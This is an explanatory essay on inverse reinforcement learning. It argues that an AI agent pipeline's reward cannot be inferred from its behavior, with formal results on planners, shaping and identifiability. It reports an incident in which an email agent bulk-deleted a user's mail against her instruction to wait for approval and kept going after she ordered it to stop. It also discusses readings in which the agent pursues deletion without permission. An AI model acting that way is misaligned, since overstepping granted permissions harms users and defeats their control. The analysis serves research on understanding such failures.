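# Why the reward of a boundedly rational agent pipeline cannot be read off its behavior

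## What it means to infer a reward from a pipeline's behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function gives a numerical score to what an agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function and an algorithm looks for behavior that scores highly. The uses of IRL include studying animal behavior and training machines from demonstrations when the right reward is too hard to write by hand (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

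An agent pipeline is a language model together with fixed code that calls it repeatedly, selects its inputs, splits up tasks, merges answers and executes actions. If a pipeline keeps producing a bad result, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or its engineers may have built it badly. These problems need different repairs, but they can look the same from the outside.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting her mail in bulk and kept going while she typed orders to stop. The same workflow had run properly for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). Yue attributed the failure to compaction, the step in which the software shortens a long history to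 fit the model's input. She said the real inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and that her instruction was lost as a result. Someone with only the log of commands could reasonably have concluded that the agent's goal was an empty inbox.

### Policy, planner and reward

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process without a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, ŝ⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and ŝ is the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A pipeline with memory breaks this condition unless the observer counts the stored history as part of the state, which the formalism allows.

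A policy π is the full map from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. It is everything that behavior can ever reveal. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and action (Skalse and Abate let the number depend on the next state as well). Between the two stands the planner p, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the agent's competence, limits and biases. A perfect planner returns a policy that collects as much reward over time as possible, while a short-sighted planner returns one that maximizes immediate reward. Any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy π is a decomposition of it. In these terms, IRL is the search for R given π and an assumed p.

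Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more data would not help. The observer still has to infer both the planner and the reward from that policy, and they prove that, with no restriction on the planner, any reward function fits any policy. The reward is therefore unidentifiable from behavior alone. To infer it, the observer has to add a normative assumption about what counts as the agent's reward or as its error, which observation cannot supply.

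A decomposition describes a policy. The notation does not require the pipeline to contain a stored reward or anything like a desire, and a log of actions is not enough to determine whether some component inside the system corresponds to R.

### The assumption of noisy rationality

Most work on IRL fills in the planner with one of a few standard forms. The simplest is perfect optimality, which a single mistake refutes. The common alternative is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

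π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected total future reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The right-hand side is the softmax function, with the sum running over all available actions b. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best action.

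When two actions differ in value by Δ, the agent chooses the better one with odds of exp(βΔ) to one. With β = 1, the error rate is about 27% for a difference of 1, about 5% for a difference of 3, and less than 1% for a difference of 5. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore rare, so an observer can use the formula to infer values from behavior. If the agent almost never takes an action, the formula implies that it values that action much less than the alternatives.

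Several arguments led to this form. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom makes an option's probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, the result is the softmax. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a short derivation for three or more actions, which assumes that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other actions available. The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so the function ψ that turns differences into odds must satisfy ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better actions are also more probable, ψ must be exponential.

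The softmax can also be justified by limited resources. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work in which it is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and has limited energy to investigate its options. Armstrong and Mindermann report that noisy rationality explains human behavior better than perfect rationality on various data sets.

These are reasonable arguments, but they carry less weight for a pipeline than for the choosers they were meant to describe. Pitis offers his axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose, not as a description of how agents do choose, and he warns that they fail when options resemble each other. For example, a noisily rational agent with two equally good options takes each half the time. If an exact copy of one is added, the agent picks one of the two identical options two thirds of the time. Pipelines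 routinely create such copies when their workers return the same suggestion twice. A more basic problem is that the softmax describes a chooser with every option in front of it, while the code around a language model often removes options before the model reads anything.

### What happens inside a pipeline

Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) define the scaffold as the code around the model that manages the order of steps, maintains the prompt and executes tools. Engineers also call it a harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide it into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store and a verification layer.

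1. Code selects the input: some files, some search results, part of the conversation. If it leaves something out, the model has to work without it.
2. A planning call turns that input into subtasks. A subtask missing from the plan gets no worker.
3. Worker calls handle the subtasks, each with its own prompt. A condition in the user's request ("ask me first") binds a worker only if the code, or the planning call, copied it into that prompt.
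4. Code merges the answers by vote, by score or by simple concatenation. Voting discards a correct answer that only one worker found, and picking the top scorer passes on any fault in the scoring.
5. Code converts the merged text into commands and runs them. It may misread the format, block the command or run it twice. As Guo and colleagues put it, a proposal is not an executed action, and an outside observer usually has only the executed ones.
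6. Code stores a record for later steps, often in shortened form, and the next round of input selection draws on whatever survived.

Agentless, a pipeline for fixing reported software bugs, is a simple example. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the first call takes the repository and the bug report and lists files that may contain the fault, the second picks out relevant passages from those files, and the third writes several candidate patches. If the first call leaves the faulty file off the list, the third never receives it, so skill at writing patches does not help.

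A single step of this kind fits in one line. Let c(s) be the text that the code builds from state s, let m(y | c(s)) be the probability that the model answers y to that text, and let e(y, s) be the action the code then executes. The policy of the whole is

π(a | s) = Σ m(y | c(s)), summed over the answers y for which e(y, s) = a.

If the code builds the same text in two different states, the model's answers have the same distribution in both, even if much more is at stake in one of them. If no answer leads to action a, the probability of a is exactly zero. An observer who assumes noisy rationality models the agent's choices with a softmax, which assigns every action a positive probability. The observer will therefore infer that the agent intensely dislikes a, and will grow more confident with more data. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the planner assumed in the inference and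 the process that produced the behavior.

### Three kinds of bound

An agent is boundedly rational when its behavior depends on both its goals and the limits on its means. A pipeline may be limited by its computation, context length or procedure.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of limited computation. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, to reduce delays. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. In Yue's account of her inbox, the bound is context length. Agentless has a procedural bound. Its steps run in a set order, so if a patch turns out to need another file, Agentless can't go back for it unless a developer has written a step for doing so.

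The softmax is justified by the idea that more effort means a higher β and fewer mistakes. Only the limit on computation resembles this; extra reasoning does not, for example, restore a deleted instruction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring human values from behavior requires richer models of bounded rationality than the softmax, and the argument seems at least as strong for systems whose bounds are set in code.

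### Noise and structural error

The easiest way to find noise is to run the same task twice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnection many times and got a different response on nearly every attempt.

A structural error is a mistake caused by how the scaffold is built, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Anthropic introduced one on March 26, 2026, with a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after an idle hour. The change was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning from the history once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. A reward function fitted to those sessions would have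 put some positive value on repetition.

Repeated runs do not cleanly separate the two kinds of error. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into variance, which changes from run to run, and squared bias, which stays the same. They took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. When they averaged the answers of several runs on a set of hard science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias did not change. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. But a scaffold that drops the same file in every run also produces an error that averaging cannot remove. The paper divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended, with no separate term for faults in the surrounding code. A high share of bias is therefore evidence that the error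 is not just noise, but not yet evidence that it comes from pursuing a goal.

Irregular behavior does not prove noise either, because a fault that follows a fixed rule can look random to someone who cannot observe its trigger. The Claude Code bug affected only sessions that had crossed the idle threshold, and it overlapped with other changes that reached different users on different dates. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

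Then there are the stakes. Under the softmax, errors become rarer as they become more expensive. An idle timer has no connection to the value of the work in the session, so there is no reason to expect the same of the errors it sets off. In Yue's case the relation seems to have run backwards: the toy inbox was small enough to escape compaction, and the inbox she cared about was not. That is one incident with the user's own diagnosis, but the mechanism is general, since important tasks are often long ones. (Real models need not obey the softmax even where no scaffold interferes. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.)

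The standard way to learn rewards from human choices is to fit one fixed rationality parameter, β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. If we apply the same method to a pipeline, we mistake errors caused by its structure for part of its reward.

### Fit, uniqueness and prediction

People who say a pipeline "is really optimizing for" something may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

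The weakest claim an observer can make when inferring a reward is that some reward function fits the behavior. This is always true if the observer is free to choose any planner, so it is uninformative. It can be false once the observer assumes a particular planner. For example, suppose a system picks A over B, B over C and C over A, with nothing else changed. No reward function would make a perfect planner strictly prefer all three choices. Skalse and Abate also cite work on natural kinds of preference that no reward function can express.

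The stronger claim that only one reward function fits the behavior is usually false, even with the correct planner, because different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. The reward is then partially identifiable, meaning that the data can only narrow it to a set of candidates.

The claim that matters in practice is that the fitted reward predicts what the pipeline will do in other environments. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard planners, the ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used in the environment that produced the data, but that this can't be guaranteed in a new environment, which for a pipeline can be just a longer inbox.

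More than one reward fits the log of what Yue's agent did that evening. One is a reward for deleting mail. Another is a reward for following whatever instructions are in the context, combined with a planner that loses some of them in compaction. The weeks on the test inbox count against the deletion reward, which predicts deletions there too, because the agent waited for approval. But a reward for deleting only mail that matters would fit both inboxes, and rereading the same logs would not rule it out. Running the real inbox again with the instruction restored after compaction would distinguish this reward from the instruction-following one. The loss of an instruction in compaction also does not explain why the agent kept deleting mail after Yue sent new orders to stop. The control loop may not have passed new messages to the model between commands, or the model may have received them and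 carried on. Either would leave the same log of commands.

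## Theorems for a known planner: which rewards produce the same behavior

An observer who knows exactly how an agent turns a reward into behavior, and also knows the agent's whole policy, still does not have enough information to determine the reward. This observer has the right planner, transition probabilities and discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Nobody knows this much about a real pipeline.

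The simplest reward function that fits an observed policy is zero everywhere. Every policy then has the same total reward, so every policy is optimal. Many less trivial rewards fit too. For a fixed policy, the long-run value of each action is a discounted sum of rewards, so if two reward functions both make the observed policy optimal, their sum does too, as does any positive multiple of either.

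Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem in 2000, in the paper that first stated IRL formally. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell characterized the ambiguity for optimal policies and for rewards that depend only on the current state. Anyone using IRL needs a single reward, so they have to add a rule for choosing one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common rule of choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is a convention, and the agent's behavior provides no evidence for it.

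### Ambiguity that more environments can remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions are different ways of writing the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward leaves a perfect planner's policy unchanged in every environment, so no experiment could tell the two versions apart. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched.

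Suppose an email agent archives everything in an inbox that contains only newsletters. Its reward may penalize newsletters, or it may penalize any unread mail. The agent's behavior on an inbox that also contained a few personal letters would distinguish the two rewards.

Amin and Singh prove that, for a perfect planner, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε) if the experimenter can set the transition probabilities at will. Here d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate. Developers of a pipeline come closer to this control than people who study animals do, because they can replace the pipeline's tools with simulated ones and decide what each command does.

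*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that most earlier work on IRL used data from one fixed environment, and that even the work with several environments aimed to reproduce the agent's behavior in those environments rather than predict it on new tasks.

### Potential shaping

One large family of rewards with identical behavior comes from potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward:

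R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gets the discounted potential of each state it enters and gives up the potential of each state it leaves. Over the first n steps of a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term except the last. After n steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain. With finitely many states the potential is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

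Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. A noisily rational agent doesn't change its behavior either, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels: it appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator. Ng and colleagues proved the result for optimal policies in 1999, and it holds for any transition probabilities.

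In effect, shaping moves reward to earlier or later points along a path. A coding agent's reward may be 10 points for passing the tests. An observer could equally suppose that the agent gets some of those points when it opens the right file and loses the same number at the end. Shehab and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. If we write the first as a reward of 1 for each step in B and the second as a penalty of 1 for each step in A, the two differ by a constant, which is what shaping adds when all states have the same potential.

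Most pipelines stop, and this limits the argument. If a run ends after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, so the invariance holds only if the potential is zero in every state where a run can end. Otherwise shaping can change behavior. For example, an agent that gains 1 point for each step before it stops has a reason to keep going, while an agent that loses 1 point for each step has a reason to finish early, even though the two rewards differ by the same constant at every step.

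### What each planner leaves open

Skalse and Abate study three planners: noisy rationality, maximum causal entropy and perfect optimality. For each one, they work out the complete set of rewards that produce the same policy.

For noisy rationality, two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. When an agent weighs an action, only the average reward over the possible next states counts. S'-redistribution can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, provided the average stays the same. It can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

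A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) agent maximizes its expected discounted reward plus a bonus, α times the entropy of its own choices at each step. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting policy is again a softmax, but over values that take the agent's future randomness into account. For example, Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections, where an agent that expects to make mistakes may prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus also favors states with many good options. With α = 1, a state with n equally good actions is worth log n more than a state with only one of them. An MCE agent can therefore choose a worse action more often than a better one, which a noisily rational agent never does. The two planners turn the same reward into different policies, but both leave the reward ambiguous up to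 shaping and redistribution.

If the planner is perfectly optimal, its behavior narrows down the reward much less. The observer can assign any value to each state, then choose any reward for which the optimal actions achieve exactly those values and each other action falls short by any positive amount.

Suppose a pipeline has only one state, in which it repeatedly chooses between writing a patch, asking the user and skipping the bug, and it does these 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If it is noisily rational with β = 1, the patch is worth log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than asking, and asking is worth log(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than skipping. Because the future is the same after every action, these differences in value are also differences in reward, so the observer knows the reward up to a constant. If instead the pipeline is a perfect planner and always writes the patch, the observer learns that the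 patch is best but cannot rank the other two actions.

When the planner is known, an agent's mistakes carry most of the information about its reward. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a noisily rational or MCE policy determines how the reward ranks all policies in that environment, while an optimal policy determines only which policies are optimal, unless the environment has a single state and two actions. If the optimal agent breaks ties in an unknown way, the observer may not learn even that. All of this assumes that the mistakes follow the formula and that the observer knows β. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same noisily rational policy.

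Economists derived the same softmax from models of dynamic discrete choice, in which the agent makes no mistakes. Each action's payoff gets a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent picks the best action given those shocks. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, this agent and the MCE agent have the same policy for the same reward, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Variation in a pipeline's behavior that looks like random choice could therefore be an exact response to text missing from the log.

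### The policy as its own reward

For MCE agents there is a short formula for the whole set of candidates. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that, with α = 1, every reward behind an observed policy π has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

where V is any bounded function of the state and E is the average over next states. Every choice of V gives a reward that fits perfectly.

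The simplest choice is V = 0. The reward is then log π(a | s), so the agent gets more reward for the actions it takes more often. This reward is useless as an explanation, and no behavior in that environment could refute it. It also fits the policy at every discount factor, because every state has a value of zero and the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. An agent that plans many steps toward a distant goal can therefore have the same policy as one that never looks past the next step and has a suitable reward for each habit. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, since identifying it requires further assumptions or other sources of information.

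The formula fails where π(a | s) is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. van der Laan and colleagues assume that every action has at least some minimum probability. A pipeline whose code blocks a command violates this assumption.

An observer can work out how much better one policy would be than another for this agent in this environment, even though the reward cannot be identified. Shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies that start from the same states is the same under every candidate reward. The observer can therefore compute this difference with log π in place of the true reward.

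To get a single reward function, economists usually fix the reward of one reference action in every state, for instance zero for doing nothing. Write a₀ for that action. Setting r(s, a₀) = 0 in the formula gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀]

which has exactly one bounded solution, so the reward is now unique. The assumption can be reasonable when there is a natural outside option. It is less reasonable for an agent that watches for urgent mail, since doing nothing is fine when the inbox is quiet and bad when something urgent has arrived. If we impose it anyway, we will get a precise answer with the error moved into the rewards of the other actions.

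The ambiguity also arises outside finite problems. Skalse and Abate assume finitely many states and actions, but van der Laan and colleagues derive their formula for general state spaces with finitely many actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to a very broad class of state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for runs of fixed length. The ambiguity is greater if the reward may also change over time, because V can then be chosen afresh at every step, as Shehab and colleagues show. They narrow the set of possible rewards by looking for the one that changes as few times as possible, and give an algorithm that finds it exactly in polynomial time. The observer again has to assume that the true reward changes that rarely.

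### Two environments or two discount factors

A second environment or discount factor can remove most of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant from maximum causal entropy (MCE) behavior under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, provided the reward is the same in both.

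We can work out what "sufficiently different" has to mean from the shaping formula. A change to the reward of each state and action goes unnoticed in the first environment if some potential Φ₁ produces it there, and goes unnoticed in the second if some potential Φ₂ does. It survives both observations only if

γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s')] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s')] − Φ₂(s) for every state s and action a

Constant potentials can always satisfy this, so the reward's additive constant always remains undetermined. If only constant potentials satisfy it, the two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to that constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses Cao and colleagues' condition in these terms, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a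 necessary and sufficient condition.

The condition fails, for example, when the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. A bonus attached to a state then doesn't change the agent's behavior under any discount factor, because the agent collects it no matter what it does.

A pipeline has no setting for its discount factor, but it often has a limit on its number of steps, and this deadline can help identify the reward in a similar way. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, on the step before it the agent also considers one more step, and so on, so a single run contains several planning problems with the same reward. Kim and colleagues published identification results for such finite runs in 2021. Cao and colleagues generalize them and give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a reward that stays the same over time. The deadline only helps if the agent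 plans around it, which a model that never sees its remaining step count cannot do.

All of these results also require the reward and the planner to stay fixed while the environment changes. Developers who give a pipeline new tools usually rewrite its prompt to describe them, and then the observer no longer knows that the runs before and after the change had the same reward.

### A reward that fails to transfer

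Imagine a pipeline that monitors a server. In state s1 the pipeline is running, and it can "stay", which keeps it in s1, or "go", which switches it off and puts it in state s2 for good. The true reward in s1 is 1 for "stay" and 0 for "go", and the reward in s2 is always 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Now let an observer infer a reward that differs from the true one by shaping, with potentials Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 10. The inferred rewards per state and action are:

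- "stay" in s1: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1
- "go" in s1: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- waiting in s2: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1

The inferred reward for switching off does no harm here, because both actions have the same value as under the true reward. A loss of 1 per step forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the value of "go" is 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. The value of "stay" is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Then an engineer adds a supervisor program that immediately restarts the pipeline whenever it switches off, so "go" now leads back to s1. The observer keeps the inferred rewards and computes the best policy for the new situation.

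| Environment | Reward function | Value of "stay" in s1 | Value of "go" in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: "go" leads to s2 | True | 10 | 0 |
| Old: "go" leads to s2 | Inferred | 10 | 0 |
| New: "go" leads to s1 | True | 10 | 9 |
| New: "go" leads to s1 | Inferred | 82 | 90 |

Under the inferred reward, the agent earns 9 points each time it switches itself off, so it should do so at every step. This gives a discounted total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, while staying once and then switching off forever gives 1 + 0.9 × 90 = 82. Under the true reward, switching off at every step earns nothing, which is the worst possible result.

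The 9 points depended on a prediction about where "go" leads, and the observer could not tell this from the number. If the observer had stored the shaping term separately for each next state, the restart would have added 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the answer would have been right. But a restart never happened in the old environment, so the data from that environment were compatible with any reward for a restart.

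Watching the pipeline in the new environment would distinguish the true reward from the inferred one. If the pipeline is noisily rational with β = 1, it would stay about 73% of the time after the change under the true reward, but only about 0.03% of the time under the inferred reward. Since both actions now lead to the same place, their odds determine the difference in their rewards. The equation for two environments gives the same result, because it forces Φ(s1) = Φ(s2) and so leaves only a constant unknown.

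The ambiguity is harmless in the original environment but not in the new one. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three planners, changing a single transition probability is enough to remove any guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any observed policy, some pairs of candidate rewards are at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment.

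Simple arithmetic shows how a tiny change can do this. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward for success and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for failure leaves the average reward unchanged. If the success rate rises to 51%, these adjustments add 20 to the average, or 20,000 if they are a million instead of a thousand. A small change in the discount factor has a similar effect. If the observer's candidate reward contains shaping for a discount factor of 0.9 and the new agent's discount factor is 0.89, the agent gets an unwanted bonus of 10 each time it enters a state with a potential of 1,000.

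These are worst cases, and a sensible observer would not choose a candidate with a million points hidden in it. The observer can exclude many of the bad candidates by limiting the size of rewards or requiring that they depend only on the state. But these are the observer's own assumptions, and they can exclude the true reward too.

Economists accept this risk because they often infer preferences precisely to predict behavior under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little to predict the effect of a cut from past data, so economists estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and simulated the market under lower ones. A developer can often run a pipeline in the new environment and observe what it does,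 but not if the reward was being inferred to decide whether running it there would be safe.

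## The argument that planner and reward cannot be separated

The observer of a real pipeline has to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is impossible without further assumptions, even for an observer who always prefers the simplest explanation. They wrote about humans, but their proofs apply to any policy. One step of the argument, however, depends on facts about people, and without it we can't conclude that a preference for simplicity leads the observer to a wrong answer.

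### Any reward fits any policy

Their Theorem 1 can be proved with a constant planner. For any policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward, so p(R) = π for every reward function R.

An email agent that deletes its user's mail is therefore compatible with a reward for deleting mail, a reward for keeping mail and a reward for writing poetry. Observing the agent in new environments doesn't rule out any of these rewards, because an unrestricted planner can produce any behavior in each environment. Whatever the agent does, the observer can add it to the policy and keep the same reward. Amin and Singh could remove ambiguity by varying the environment because they assumed a perfectly optimal planner.

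Bayesian inference runs into the same gap. To judge how well a reward R explains the behavior, the observer has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and this requires P(p), the probability of each planner before any behavior comes in. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

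Suppose someone wants to act on the inferred reward, for instance by giving it to a more capable agent. The loss from a bad choice is the regret. If V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R from a given starting state, then

Reg(π, R) = max_π' V(π', R) − V(π, R)

and Armstrong and Mindermann take over this bound, which holds for every policy π:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_π',R Reg(π', R)

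Whatever policy we follow, our regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be false. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because standing there short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reading in the shower or the reading for baking cakes is false. An observer who sees behavior produced by an unknown planner is in a similar position.

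The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. If R is a candidate, so is −R, and the best policy for −R is the worst policy for R. Adding the two regrets of the same policy cancels its own value:

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = max_π' V(π', R) − min_π' V(π', R)

At least one of the two regrets must be half of this gap or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the bound.

For example, suppose an agent decides once whether to keep or delete a message, with R = 1 for keeping and −1 for deleting, so the gap is 2. An agent that keeps the message has a regret of 0 under R and 2 under −R. One that flips a coin has a regret of 1 under both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret across the two. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, where the agent does best by alternating between them and loses half of the attainable value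 whichever state has the reward.

This bound is a worst case over all reward functions and does not estimate how often an inference goes wrong. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) thought that the bound had taken little work to carry over and recommended emphasizing the paper's results on simplicity instead. Everitt and colleagues did not find their own theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves effectively no connection between the observed and the true reward. They get positive results by assuming that the designers have secured the signal in some states and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. The counterpart for a pipeline would be a set of tasks so short that the developers are confident the scaffold drops nothing.

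### Five decompositions of one policy

Consider an email agent with two states and two actions. In state s1, the model's context contains the user's instruction to wait for approval, and the agent asks before deleting anything. In state s2, the scaffold has dropped the instruction, and the agent deletes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" decompositions that fit any such policy π while explaining nothing about it:

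- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −R_π.

The last of these uses a construction that works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

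The agent's developer would probably prefer a decomposition in which the reward is 1 for asking and 0 for deleting in both states, and the planner picks the better action when it has the instruction and the worse one when it doesn't. Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner gives a fifth decomposition.

| Decomposition | Ask in s1 | Delete in s1 | Ask in s2 | Delete in s2 | Where the agent errs |
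|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nowhere |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | In both states |
| Developer's | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | In s2 |
| Developer's, signs flipped | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | In s1 |

All five produce the same actions, but they differ in which actions count as mistakes. On the developer's reading, the agent should have asked in s2 but didn't. With the signs flipped, the agent is trying to delete mail without permission, and it errs by asking whenever the instruction is present.

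If we only want to predict this agent, it doesn't matter which one we choose. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but a scientist can use either one. With rewards, the choice matters as soon as someone tries to satisfy the reward or gives it to a better planner. A perfect planner would always ask under the developer's reward, never ask under the flipped reward, and keep deleting mail in s2 under R_π.

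An observer who cares about behavior in a new environment can also avoid choosing a single explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions an agent might take, given that several world models fit its behavior. A world model here includes both the agent's rewards and its beliefs about how its environment works.

### Why simplicity does not rule them out

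The usual way around a result like Theorem 1 is Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and scientists choose a simple one. Perhaps the observer can likewise choose the simplest pair of planner and reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They write K_L for the complexity in a programming language L. A long string of nines has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

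They then ask how much code it takes to turn one decomposition into another. Given any pair (p, R) that fits the policy, a program can apply p to R to get π and then build a degenerate pair from π. For instance, R_π can be computed by running π on the state and returning 1 if the output matches the action and 0 otherwise. To get (−p, −R), the program adds two minus signs. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program.

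If we convert the shortest pair that fits the policy, each degenerate pair we get is at most c bits longer, which proves Proposition 7. Proposition 8, that the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c, holds because we can convert either pair into the other. Both proofs also apply to agents that aren't human. For a pipeline written in Python, the wrapper that does the conversion is a few more lines of Python.

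Both propositions depend on the language. Someone could design a language in which the developer's decomposition is the single character "0" and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. Their condition excludes such languages by definition, though they note that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. The exclusion seems fair, because the greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison in any ordinary language.

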